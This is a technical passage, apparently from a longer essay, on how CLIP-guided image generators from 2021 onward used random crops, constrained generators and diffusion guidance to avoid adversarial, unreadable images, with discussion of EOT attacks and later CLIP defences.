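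The most important alteration in the notebooks was the random crop, which users called a cutout or simply a cut. In the usual version, the program picks a square whose side is a random length between CLIP's input size and the shorter side of the picture, places it at random so that it fits inside the picture, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. For a picture 512 pixels square, the side of the crop is

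$$\ell = 224+u\,(512-224)$$

with $u$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The smallest crop covers 19% of the picture and keeps every pixel. The largest covers all of it and merges about five pixels into one. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel can therefore survive in a small crop but mostly averages out in a large one, while a cat's face looks like a cat's face at both scales.

The gradient passes back through the resizing only to the pixels inside the crop, so the corners of the picture get much less guidance from CLIP than the middle. In a 512-pixel picture, any crop wider than 256 pixels includes the centre, but a corner pixel appears only when a crop lies exactly against the two edges that meet there.

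Crowson and colleagues cropped copies of the image, then flipped, tilted and recoloured them and added noise. Frans and colleagues used eight copies, each with a random change of perspective followed by a random crop. Liu and colleagues changed the image's colours, shifted and resized it, and applied random cutout, which blanks out a patch and is unrelated to the notebooks' cutouts.

To illustrate the effect of averaging with invented numbers, suppose the optimizer could make one of two small changes to an image. The first adds a fragile pattern that raises the score by 0.10 in only one of sixteen views. The second makes a cat slightly more visible, which raises the score by 0.05 in all sixteen.

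| Change | Gain in the one view that suits the pattern | Average gain over 16 views |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile pattern | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Visible cat | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If CLIP were always given the one view that suits the pattern, the gradient would favour the pattern by two to one, but with sixteen views it favours the cat by eight to one. The program also draws new views in every round, so a pattern that suits one round's crops will probably fail in the next. Because Adam averages gradients over many rounds, a direction that appears only once has little effect on the picture.

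The example assumes that the pattern works in only one of the sixteen views. If it worked in nine, its average gain would be 0.056 and the gradient would push the image more strongly toward the pattern than toward the cat.

### Three explanations from the time

People who used random views in 2021 and 2022 agreed that they helped but gave different reasons. Crowson and colleagues wrote that the gradient from a single image is "quite noisy" and that averaging over altered copies makes each update steadier. If the errors in the views were independent, sixteen views would cut the typical error to a quarter. Crops overlap, so the real reduction is smaller, but it is still a sound reason to use many crops in a round instead of one.

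Noise in the gradient doesn't explain the dog. CLIP always gives the same image the same score, so the gradient for one fixed view has no sampling error for averaging to remove. That gradient may still change sharply from one round to the next, but the optimizer raised the dog's score anyway. The problem was that this score could rise without a cat appearing in the image.

Switching to random views changes the optimizer's objective, even with one view per round. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that builds a 3D object from a text and, in each round, scores a picture of the object from a new random camera position. Each gradient is a noisy estimate, but over many rounds the object has to score well from all sides. Using more views per round reduces the noise, while the range of views determines which images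 can score well.

Liu and colleagues' explanation does fit the dog. To raise the average, an adversarial change has to work on most of the altered copies at once, which is much harder than fooling CLIP on one image. They added that the alterations shouldn't make the score less meaningful, because CLIP learned from pictures with varied colours, positions and viewpoints. In their demonstration, FGSM no longer produced a falsely high score once they replaced the plain CLIP score with AugCLIP. However, FGSM takes a single step and is about the weakest attack in common use. Its failure shows that the average is harder to fool, but not how well it would resist the hundreds of steps that an image program takes.

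Frans and colleagues altered the drawings to force them to stay recognizable under distortion. The formula contains only CLIP's scores, so it can enforce recognition by CLIP but not by human viewers. In another comparison, they optimized a plain grid of 224 by 224 pixels with the same crops and perspective changes they had used for the strokes. The result had interesting textures, but the colours and shapes didn't form a picture. CLIP's recognition under distortion was therefore not enough to produce a readable image when the optimizer could set every pixel. It was enough for the drawings because using strokes had already ruled out most noise-like images.

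Liu and colleagues' account is the best supported of these, and noise reduction explains why more copies work better than fewer. In their account, random views only make adversarial images harder to find, and how much harder depends on which views the program uses.

### Which alteration cured which fault

Crowson and colleagues compared pictures made without alterations, with a single kind of alteration, and with all of them together. They reported a different benefit for each of three kinds:

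- Affine changes, which shift, rotate, scale or slant the whole image, reduced clutter and unwanted repeats of the subject.
- Perspective changes, which make the image look as though someone were viewing it at an angle, gave scenes more consistent 3D geometry.
- Random noise separated the foreground more clearly from the background.

They list flips and colour changes in their standard settings but report no separate effect for either.

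The paper doesn't explain these results. A plausible cause of the noise result is that noise hides faint texture more easily than a subject that stands out strongly, so the optimizer can score better by increasing contrast. The repeated subjects may be partly a side effect of the crops. CLIP compares every crop with the whole prompt, so a crop that shows only background would score better if it contained another copy of the subject. Crowson and colleagues recognized that a crop might cut out an important object, but wrote that this caused no problems in practice.

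The paper's evidence is a few example pictures, with no ratings, no count of how often each fault occurred and no repeated runs from different starting noise, so a reader can't tell how much of the visible difference is luck. The paper's section is titled "Number of Augmentations", but it compares kinds of alteration and doesn't vary the number of copies. The caption is also unclear about whether the pictures labelled "unaugmented" still used random crops. If they did, the comparison shows only what the other alterations add to cropping.

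Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison of their own four alterations. They found that each affected the picture differently and that using all four gave the best-looking results. Beside each picture they printed its AugCLIP score, computed with all four alterations. These scores are weak evidence because the run with all four alterations had optimized that exact score, while the other runs had optimized slightly different ones.

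### The same average as an attack

Four years before AugCLIP, security researchers had used the same kind of average for the opposite purpose. Ordinary adversarial images often stop working when a camera sees them from a new angle or in different light, and many people took this as a sign that they posed little danger outside the laboratory. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round the problem by including the changes of view in the optimization. They call the method Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. It starts from an object $x$ and looks for an altered version $x'$ that a classifier will assign to a wrong class $y$:

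$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\log P\big(y\mid a(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(a(x'),a(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is AugCLIP with a classifier's log-probability in place of the CLIP score. The second penalizes the visible difference $d$ between the altered object and the original, measured as a distance between colours, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. At each step the program samples new transformations and follows the gradient back through them, as the notebooks do with crops.

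Athalye and colleagues tested the method by altering 1,000 photographs, each toward a randomly chosen wrong class. They then made 1,000 new random views of each altered photograph by resizing, rotating, shifting, and brightening or darkening it, and adding noise. On average, the classifier assigned the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of these views and the right class to 0.9%.

The researchers then tried solid objects. Their program kept the shape fixed and changed only the surface colours, so that the object would fool the classifier from any side. Across 200 combinations of a computer model and a wrong class, the classifier reported that class in 83.4% of random views. The researchers also printed two of the objects in colour, which people could still recognize as a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs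 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10.

The main objection to random views as a safeguard is that an adversarial object can still score well on average across them, as the turtle does when it is classified as a rifle over a wide range of views. In the toy example, the turtle corresponds to a pattern that works in most of the views, and averaging only selects for such a pattern.

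Unlike CLIP guidance, EOT has a second term that penalizes changes to the original image. Athalye and colleagues used it to keep the optimizer close to a turtle, so anything it found would look like a turtle to people. An ordinary VQGAN+CLIP run starts from noise and has no such penalty, so it can change the whole picture. Drawing a rifle is usually an easier way to score highly as a rifle from every angle than hiding a robust pattern on a turtle. Averaging over random views therefore makes a readable picture more likely, but it can't guarantee one because a hidden pattern could also score well.

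The two methods are most similar when a user edits an existing picture with the notebook's optional penalty for moving away from the starting latent. The program then maximizes the picture's average match to the text over random views, minus a penalty for distance from the original. EOT's objective has the same form, but it measures distance between colours, while the notebook measures it between latents. Setting the penalty's weight high to protect a photograph also makes it harder to visibly change the picture to match the text.

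An attack must change an image more to work across a wider range of views. Athalye and colleagues found that an image needed a larger change to survive rotation, shifting and resizing than to survive only rotation of up to 30 degrees. By their measure, their 3D objects needed changes about a hundred times larger per pixel than their flat images did, though the objects and settings also differed. A large enough change becomes visible, so a wider range of views makes an attack harder to hide.

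Dream Fields, a 3D program by Jain and colleagues, lets the optimizer change an object's shape as well as its colours. It averages over camera positions, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle, but has no original object to stay close to. It produced recognizable flower arrangements, a slug and a sculpture of a rooster. When the camera moved through only a narrow arc, the program tended to build flat objects like billboards, which look right from the front. Moving the camera all the way round made these score poorly.

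Random views alone didn't produce good objects. Guided only by the CLIP score, the program filled the field of view and made semi-transparent clouds near the camera. Jain and colleagues describe severe artifacts that scored well with CLIP but didn't satisfy people. They also varied the views by placing a different background behind the object each time, but the optimizer filled the scene with opaque material that hid the background. This made the views more alike without improving the object. Random backgrounds gave sharp, separate objects only when the researchers added a penalty that kept most of the scene transparent.

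### Tests on CLIP since 2025

Recent work on protecting CLIP from attack has measured how much random views help. The simplest defence makes several altered copies of a possibly tampered image and averages CLIP's predictions for them. Su and Balogh tested this with nine flipped and cropped copies. On images attacked as described earlier, it raised accuracy from 0.11% to 8.63%, with results for individual collections between 0.11% and 32.56%. The averaged prediction was still wrong more than nine times out of ten, even though the attacker had not accounted for crops or flips, so real adversarial patterns are evidently less fragile than the one in the toy example.

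Su and Balogh's own method makes better use of the views. It flips an image and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, recording how CLIP's vector moves each time. For a normal photograph, the vector moves in scattered directions. For an attacked one, the movements tend to line up, which suggests that every alteration undoes some of the attack. The method uses this shared direction to correct the vector, and accuracy on attacked images rose to 80.94%, higher than CLIP's accuracy on the untouched ones. Su and Balogh traced this surprising result to the attack itself, which pushes an image away from its correct label and so leaves information about what that label was. When the attacker instead raised the match with a chosen wrong label, which is closer to what CLIP guidance does, accuracy on a subset of six collections fell from about 81% to 35%.

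The most relevant test for image generation is the one in which the attacker knows about the defence. Su and Balogh gave the attacker full access to the alterations and settings, and used EOT to compute gradients through the random views. Average accuracy over six collections fell from 76.67% to 7.21%, with the same limit of 4/255 on each colour value. A CLIP-guided image program is in a similar position to this attacker, because its gradient also passes through the random views meant to prevent unreadable images. The test shows that changes far too small to alter what a picture depicts can get past a defence based on random views. It doesn't show how often an optimizer free to redraw the whole picture would produce such changes, and the notebooks' results suggest that it often didn't.

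Most other recent defences are tested against a weaker attacker. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's label probabilities stay fairly stable when a clean image is slightly shifted or otherwise distorted, but vary more when the image has been attacked. They use this difference to decide which images need correcting. But their attacker works on plain CLIP and never sees the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard way to evaluate such methods and defends it as realistic, since an attacker may have the public model without knowing what a company has added to it. That assumption is fair for a company's classifier, but it can't apply to a program that follows the gradient through its own crops.

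Malik and colleagues build on a finding that CLIP's response to an attacked image can be deceptively stable under weak noise, and that stronger noise is needed to expose the attack. If patterns found during image generation behave the same way, weak noise added to the notebooks' copies would do little to discourage them.

Fort and Whitaker tested random views by optimizing pixels directly, without a generator. Raising the CLIP score without random views produced noise-like patterns. Adding the views and averaging over three CLIP models gave the image some structure but didn't make it coherent. They report that the extra models improved quality only marginally, so most of the structure probably came from the views. The image became readable when they also built it from layers ranging in resolution from a single pixel to the full 224 by 224, and optimized all the layers together.

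Their final method needed only two kinds of alteration, shifts of up to 56 pixels and fairly strong noise. It applied them to 32 copies of the image in each of 100 steps. They call both alterations crucial, but neither the alterations nor the layers were enough alone. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) applies the same method, including the layers, random shifts and noise, to a newer vision-language model.

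## Limiting what the optimizer can change

Random views make adversarial images harder to find, but the optimizer can still find them. Programs of the period also restricted what the optimizer could change. It adjusted the input to a system that could draw only certain kinds of picture, such as a pen-stroke renderer or a trained generator, instead of setting every pixel.

| What the program adjusts | Adjustable numbers | What this rules out | Drawbacks |
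|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | Nothing | Usually unreadable without further help |
| 256 pen strokes | 2,816 to 3,840 | Most fine texture | Pictures look like drawings |
| BigGAN's latent | Noise vectors and 1,000 category weights | Most pictures unlike its training photographs | Unusual subjects often fail |
| VQGAN's latent, 512 × 512 | 262,144 | Local texture its decoder can't draw | Little control over composition |

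VQGAN's codebook limits the picture far more than you would expect from its 262,144 numbers, so the count of numbers is a poor measure of how tight a restriction is. Diffusion models, which came into use later in 2021, restrict the picture again at every step.

### Pen strokes

CLIPDraw's restriction involves no training at all. Each stroke is a Bézier curve, a smooth line whose path depends on a few control points. With four points $P_0,\dots,P_3$, the curve is

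$$B(u)=(1-u)^3P_0+3(1-u)^2u\,P_1+3(1-u)u^2P_2+u^3P_3$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Frans and colleagues gave each stroke between three and five control points, a thickness, and a colour with a transparency value, which makes 11 to 15 numbers. A renderer turns the strokes into pixels by a calculation that has a gradient, so the CLIP gradient can move a control point or change a colour. The program scatters the strokes at random on a white background and never adds or removes any.

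The 256 strokes together have at most 3,840 adjustable numbers, about a fortieth as many as the pixel grid. Each stroke has a single colour along its whole length, so moving or recolouring it changes many pixels at once. Outlines and simple shapes need only a few strokes, but a pattern that alternated from pixel to pixel across the picture would need far more than 256.

Frans and colleagues compared CLIPDraw with BigGAN, as well as with the unsuccessful pixel grid, on the same prompts. BigGAN gave sharp, detailed images but failed on prompts outside its generator's range. CLIPDraw produced recognizable drawings for a wide variety of prompts. Frans and colleagues did not choose these examples to illustrate a point, as they did most others in the paper. However, they collected no ratings, so readers can judge the comparison only from one set of pictures.

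Using fewer strokes restricts the optimizer more. For "The Eiffel Tower", 16 strokes gave a few straight lines. With 32 and 64, the tower had a square base and triangular scaffolding, and higher counts added background colour and complex lighting. Frans and colleagues suggest that a very low count reveals the most basic forms of a visual concept and could suit icon design.

Frans and colleagues acknowledge that a drawing made of strokes can match the prompt closely by CLIP's measure and still look messy and ugly to a person. They suggest adding a stricter constraint, such as requiring the drawing to fool a GAN's discriminator. They also found it hard to specify details like which side of the picture a sailboat should be on.

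### Big Sleep and BigGAN's 1,000 categories

BigGAN takes noise and a class vector with one entry for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. During training, the class vector always had a 1 for the photograph's category and 0 everywhere else. The noise enters the generator at several depths, as The Gradient's *BigGanEx* explains, and Big Sleep adjusts the vector for each depth separately.

Weights & Biases' *Image Generation Based on Abstract Concepts Using CLIP + BigGAN* reproduces the central part of Murdock's code. In each round, the program takes 128 random square crops, each between 50% and 95% of the picture's width. If $\bar s$ is their average CLIP score, the loss is

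$$L=-100\,\bar s+L_{\text{noise}}+L_{\text{class}}$$

The noise term penalizes noise vectors whose numbers no longer look like draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the kind BigGAN received in training. It checks their mean, spread, lopsidedness and the weight of their tails. The class term leaves the largest class weight alone and penalizes the other 999 weights $c_j$:

$$L_{\text{class}}=\frac{1}{999}\sum_{j}(50\,c_j)^2$$

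Both terms keep the latent near the inputs for which BigGAN had learned to generate photographs. The class term still allowed Big Sleep to blend a handful of categories, but not hundreds. A second category at half strength adds about 0.63 to the loss, which a rise of only 0.006 in the average CLIP score would offset. A hundred extra categories at half strength would need a rise of 0.63, which is out of reach in practice.

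Blending let the program go somewhat beyond ImageNet's categories. AI Weirdness' *Searching for Bernie*, a first-hand account of using it, includes a passable "giraffe in the Great British Bakeoff", although neither the giraffe nor the television programme is one of those categories. Other prompts failed. "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" gained finer and finer texture but still looked like a dog. "Spiderman delivering pizza" became chaotic, briefly recovered, and ended as a blank white image. Three attempts at a photo of Bernie Sanders produced neon blobs, and a later one produced a tiny figure.

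Collapses like these "happened all the time", according to AI Weirdness, when the search reached extreme values. The documentation of *Big Sleep*, a packaged version of Murdock's program, says that a run often "steers off the manifold into noise", meaning away from the kinds of picture the generator had learned to make, because BigGAN depends on classes. One setting limits how many classes the program may use, for example to 15, but the documentation warns that the extra stability may reduce expressive range. Another setting saves the best picture of the run, but it relies on the CLIP score to choose it.

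The dogs had a more specific cause. Weights & Biases started every run from the same latent, which decoded to a dog. In October 2022 Crowson, posting as RiversHaveWings (2022), returned to BigGAN and reported that it kept producing dogs when the class vector started from Big Sleep's distribution. She replaced that distribution with 1,000 random numbers from a bell curve, divided by $\sqrt{1000}$ to give the vector a length of about 1, as in training. The new vectors contained negative weights, which were absent from BigGAN's training, but this hardly seemed to matter, and the dogs disappeared. Her search algorithm also differed from Big Sleep's, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that BigGAN could produce a wider range of images than Big Sleep found.

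### FuseDream's search

Liu and colleagues treated the failures of CLIP and BigGAN partly as a search problem. An optimizer that follows the gradient climbs to the nearest peak in the score, and a peak near a dog may be far lower than one elsewhere. FuseDream, their program, deals with this in two stages. It first draws 10,000 random latents, scores the resulting pictures with AugCLIP, the average over random views, and keeps the best few. It then combines these $k$ latents using adjustable weights and optimizes the latents and weights together:

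$$\max_{\{z_i\},\{w_i\}}\; s_{\text{Aug}}\Big(G\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i z_i\Big),\,t\Big)$$

Each $z_i$ includes both noise and a class input, each weight $w_i$ starts at $1/k$, and $k$ is at most about 15. The sum is still one BigGAN latent, so the formula adds no new pictures, but it changes how easily the optimizer moves between the ones BigGAN can already generate. Raising a single weight moves the whole latent a long way towards one of the promising starts. Without the weights, hundreds of numbers would have to change together to make the same step.

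Optimization also needs a suitable starting point. When Liu and colleagues drew the initial class input from a standard normal distribution instead of from BigGAN's learned class representations, the images were still noise after optimization. Crowson succeeded with random class vectors, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because she randomized the category weights, one stage earlier in the model, and scaled them to the right length for BigGAN.

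On a GTX 3090 graphics card, choosing the starting points took about 100 seconds and the 1,000 optimization steps took another 80. Liu and colleagues also tried BasinCMA, a search method that doesn't need a gradient. It failed to make a realistic pineapple or motorbike helmet in about five minutes, but produced pictures related to the prompts after half an hour.

FuseDream was then tested on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each picture, a model had to pick the caption it was generated from out of 100. The paper ran this test once with CLIP and once with a retrieval model that had not been used to make the pictures. It also reported the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower values are better.

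| Pictures | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, separate model | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% | 6.1 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9% | 28.8% | 66.5 |
| FuseDream, k = 10 | 98.5% | 66.1% | 21.9 |

According to CLIP, Big Sleep's pictures matched their captions better than real photographs did, but the separate model could match fewer than a third of the pictures to their captions. Some of that gap may reflect style, since the separate model was trained on COCO photographs and Big Sleep's pictures often look like paintings. FuseDream used the same family of generator and did almost as well as the photographs on the separate test. Both programs used random views, so most of FuseDream's improvement over Big Sleep probably came from its search, although their views and penalties also differed.

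A better search couldn't find images that BigGAN was unable to generate. For "a dog near a boat", FuseDream produced a boat with a dog-like sail. Liu and colleagues addressed this by generating two pictures, shrinking one and pasting it onto the other at one of nine positions. The program optimized both pictures to match the text and, as a secondary aim, to make the pasted picture resemble the area it covered so that the join wouldn't show. This produced separate, recognizable objects, but the program had to try 18 combinations of size and position for each prompt.

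### Pixels without a generator

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) showed in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* that optimizing pixels directly can produce recognizable pictures, including a panda as a mad scientist and the actor Hugh Jackman, although the failure of the pixel grid in 2021 had made a generator look necessary. They used random shifts and tilts, colour changes and noise. Unlike the 2021 pixel test, they also penalized differences between neighbouring pixels and, less heavily, large pixel values, and they raised the resolution gradually. The picture started at 64 pixels square, grew to 128 after 900 steps, and reached 224 after 1,800, so the program had to settle the broad layout before it could add fine detail.

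Without a generator, nothing filters CLIP's own associations. Kazemi and colleagues found that the prompt "A beautiful landscape" produced pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe in all three attempts. For one actress's name, the checker flagged 94 of 100 pictures. The checker also uses a CLIP model, so it may share some of these associations, but the researchers themselves saw nudity in pictures whose prompts hadn't asked for it. BigGAN, trained on photographs of 1,000 ordinary categories, would have had difficulty producing much of this.

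### Layers instead of a generator

Direct Ascent Synthesis, Fort and Whitaker's method, also starts from pixels but optimizes all its resolutions at once, under random shifts and noise, instead of in stages. It represents the picture as a sum of layers $P_r$, each $r$ by $r$ pixels, and enlarges them all to full size before adding them:

$$x=\sum_{r}\mathrm{enlarge}(P_r)$$

The coarsest layer is a single pixel that sets the colour of the whole picture, and the finest has the full resolution. Whitaker had already implemented the idea in *ImStack*, a small library that by default used a few layers, each twice as wide as the last. According to its documentation, changing one ordinary pixel affects very little of the image, so optimizing pixels directly is often slow and gives noisy results.

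The layers don't rule out any picture, because the finest one could produce every picture by itself. They change which pictures the optimizer reaches first. Suppose one coarse pixel covers a block of 16 by 16 fine pixels, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the score for fine pixel $i$. If the program enlarges the layer by repeating each pixel, the gradient for the coarse pixel is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial c}=\sum_{i=1}^{256}g_i$$

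If the whole block should get lighter, the 256 gradients add up, and in plain gradient ascent the coarse layer moves every pixel in the block 256 times as far as the finest layer does. If the gradients alternate between plus and minus like a chessboard, they cancel and the coarse layer doesn't move. Broad shapes therefore develop quickly, while pixel-level patterns grow only through the finest layers. Other optimizers change the ratio, but the alternating gradients still cancel. FuseDream's weights similarly make large coordinated changes easy without making new pictures possible.

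Fort and Whitaker report that the method can generate pictures from text and transfer styles without any training. Its pictures also have roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs, where the strength of a pattern falls with the square of its fineness. They conclude that models built to classify or compare images "inherently contain powerful generative capabilities". If they are right, CLIP already contained much of the information about what a subject looks like, and the generators of 2021 mainly kept the search away from noise.

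Independent measurements support only part of this. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 10,000 COCO captions. Direct Ascent Synthesis's FID improved from 161.8 with one CLIP model to 121.6 with three, a larger gain than the marginal one Fort and Whitaker had described. Kazemi and colleagues' method scored 140.1 with one CLIP model. It also had by far the highest average CLIP score, 0.61 compared with 0.23 for Direct Ascent Synthesis with one model. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute that high score to overfitting. They were presenting a competing method, though, and may not have found the best settings for the others.

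Their own program uses a small neural network that takes a position in the picture and returns a colour. Different layers of the network control different levels of detail, and the program adjusts them from coarse to fine. Removing that schedule raised FID on 1,000 captions from 107.1 to 185.1, which is good evidence that the order in which detail appears matters. The full version had an FID of 72.5 on the larger test, but it started from a network fitted to a blurred photograph, and it steered towards the CLIP vectors of real photographs. Without this help it scored 92.7, still better than Direct Ascent Synthesis.

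FuseDream's FID of 21.9 is far lower than any of these. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because FID tends to rise when the sample is smaller, but sample size can't explain a gap this large. CLIP and a suitable way of building the picture are enough to make many subjects recognizable, but making them look like photographs still required a generator trained on photographs.

### Pictures from inside a language model

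In January 2026, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* used Direct Ascent Synthesis to study vision-language models, which pass images through a vision encoder and process the output together with text. Earlier work had suggested that these models represent a word and a picture of the same thing similarly only in their middle and late layers. The researchers tested this by making a picture to match a word's internal representation at a chosen layer.

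The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 language layers. For a word such as "Jupiter", the researchers recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, which left a vector for what was distinctive about Jupiter. They then optimized a plain grey picture for 600 steps so that its vector at that layer pointed the same way. The picture was made of 23 image layers, from 8 to 448 pixels wide. Together these had about 4.8 million adjustable numbers, eight times as many as the finished picture has colour values.

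GPT-5, which had taken no part in the optimization, was then asked what each picture showed. When the question gave the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals made from layer 1, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons, where a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. It almost never recognized famous people or nationalities. Without the category, it did reliably well only on animals, recognizing about 45% of them. Layer 1 is early only within the language part of the model, because the image has already passed through the entire vision encoder.

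Recognition fell almost to zero for pictures made from layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered for later layers. The drop may be specific to Gemma, since a second model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such drop when the researchers tested it with animal pictures. Failed recognition is also hard to interpret because the optimizer may not have found a suitable picture.

Many of the pictures contained the written word instead of the thing it named. GPT-5 recognized many others, but most people would not have. The layers, shifts and noise had produced patterns that a second model could recognize, which is a weaker achievement than producing pictures that people can recognize.

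## Steering a diffusion model with CLIP gradients

A diffusion model can produce a picture without CLIP, whereas the basic VQGAN+CLIP loop has nothing to optimize without the CLIP loss. In 2021 Crowson used the CLIP gradient to nudge each of the diffusion model's steps towards the text. Her program passes through each noise level only once, rather than searching until the score stops rising. After every nudge except the last, the denoiser (the network that predicts the noise) processes the whole picture again.

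### Classifier guidance

Crowson's method adapts classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen ImageNet category. At each step, the model predicts a mean and a variance for the next, slightly less noisy image, then draws that image at random from a bell curve. Classifier guidance shifts the mean:

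$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(\mu_\theta(x_t)+\gamma\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),\;\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current noisy image and $x_{t-1}$ is the next one. $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution, and $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma_\theta$ are the mean and variance from a diffusion model with weights $\theta$. A separate classifier with weights $\phi$ gives $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$, the probability that the noisy image belongs to category $y$. $\nabla_{x_t}$ is the gradient with respect to the noisy image's colour values, and $\gamma$ is the guidance scale.

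The formula comes from multiplying two probabilities, the diffusion model's for the next image and the classifier's for the category given that image. If the steps are small, the classifier's log-probability is nearly a straight line over the narrow range that the bell curve covers. Write $g$ for its slope and $x$ for the next image. The logarithm of the product is then

$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+(x-\mu)^{\top}g=-\tfrac12(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)+\text{constant}$$

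The right-hand side describes the same bell curve with its mean moved by $\Sigma g$. For a single colour value with a variance of 0.01 and a slope of 3, the mean moves by 0.03, which is small compared with the curve's standard deviation of 0.1. A guidance scale of 10 would move the mean by 0.3, or three standard deviations.

By this derivation the correct scale is 1, but it worked badly. Dhariwal and Nichol found that the classifier gave their finished pictures a probability of about 50% for the intended category, although the pictures didn't look like it. For a diffusion model with no category input, the FID was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at a scale of 1 and 12.0 at a scale of 10. Using a scale of $\gamma$ is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power $\gamma$. If that probability is twice as high for one image as for another, a scale of 10 increases the ratio to $2^{10}$,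 or about a thousand to one. A higher scale also reduced variety. Between scales of 1 and 10, the share of generated pictures that resembled real photographs rose from 56% to 76%, while the share of real photographs that resembled something the model generated fell from 65% to 44%.

### CLIP in place of the classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol suggested steering a diffusion model with text by using "a noisy version of CLIP". Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, wrote out the substitution. With $f$ and $g$ now standing for CLIP's image and text encoders and $c$ for the text, the new mean is

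$$\hat\mu=\mu_\theta(x_t)+\gamma\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

Programs based on Crowson's replace this product with the squared spherical distance from the VQGAN+CLIP loop and move the image to reduce it. Neither the product nor the distance is a probability, so the theory no longer gives a correct scale, and users had to find one by trial. The documentation for Clay Mullis's command-line version of Crowson's program recommends a scale of about 1,000 to 2,000 for most models but only about 5 for the 64-pixel one, "for unclear reasons". It also warns that results can be unstable and that some captions need their own setting.

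The larger difficulty was noise. Dhariwal and Nichol had trained their classifier on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's, but the public CLIP had learned from ordinary pictures, and $x_t$ looks nothing like one for most of a diffusion run. If the noise has strength $\sigma=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, the picture underneath has strength $\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}$. At $\sigma=0.9$ the noise is about twice as strong as the picture, so a gradient from CLIP would carry little information about what the picture is going to show.

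Training a new CLIP on noisy images would have solved this, but *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images* (Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried, 2022) called that impractical. OpenAI had the computing power to do it for GLIDE. In the GLIDE paper, Nichol and colleagues still credit Crowson with showing that the public CLIP could guide a diffusion model.

### One guided step

Crowson's solution was to give CLIP a cleaned-up version of the picture at every step. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider*, part of a later port of Disco Diffusion to a general library of image models, contains the whole calculation:

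1. The program uses the denoiser's noise prediction to compute a clean-image estimate.
2. It blends this estimate with the noisy image.
3. It takes random cutouts of the blend.
4. It computes the average loss over the cutouts, as in VQGAN+CLIP.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss to the blend, and from there through the denoiser to the noisy image.

The sampler then uses this gradient where classifier guidance would use the classifier's.

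The clean-image estimate is

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x-\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x)}{\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}}$$

where $x$ is the noisy image and $\epsilon_\theta(x)$ is the predicted noise. Because training penalizes the squared error of that prediction, the best estimate is an average over all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise. If the noisy image could equally well become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the estimate is a blur of both. The CLIP score of the blur is not the average score of the two cats, so the gradient is only approximate. The approximation is worst at the start, when very different pictures are still possible. Nichol and colleagues suspected that these blurry images, like noisy ones, were too far from CLIP's training data, and that this was why programs using the public CLIP needed so many distortions and extra penalties.

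The second step in the code is

$$x_{\text{in}}=\sigma\,\hat x_0+(1-\sigma)\,x$$

At $\sigma=0.9$, the blend consists of 90% clean-image estimate and 10% noisy image. At $\sigma=0.1$ the proportions are reversed, but by then the noisy image is almost clean. If the estimate contained no noise of its own, the noise in the blend would have a strength of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$:

| Noise in $x$ | Weight of the estimate | Weight of the noisy image | Noise in the blend |
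|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The noise that reaches CLIP therefore never exceeds 0.25, an eighth of the full range of colour values, which runs from −1 to 1.

One could give CLIP the clean-image estimate alone, as Avrahami and colleagues did. The blend also changes the route the gradient takes. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss at the blend, the gradient at the noisy image is

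$$\nabla_x L=\sigma\left(\frac{\partial\hat x_0}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}G+(1-\sigma)\,G$$

The first term passes back through the denoiser, so it includes the effect that changing one noisy colour value can have on a wide area of the estimate, for instance by making an ambiguous shape more likely to become a head. The second term goes straight to the pixels, as it would in a program with no generator. Most of the weight is on the first term at the start of a run and on the second by the end.

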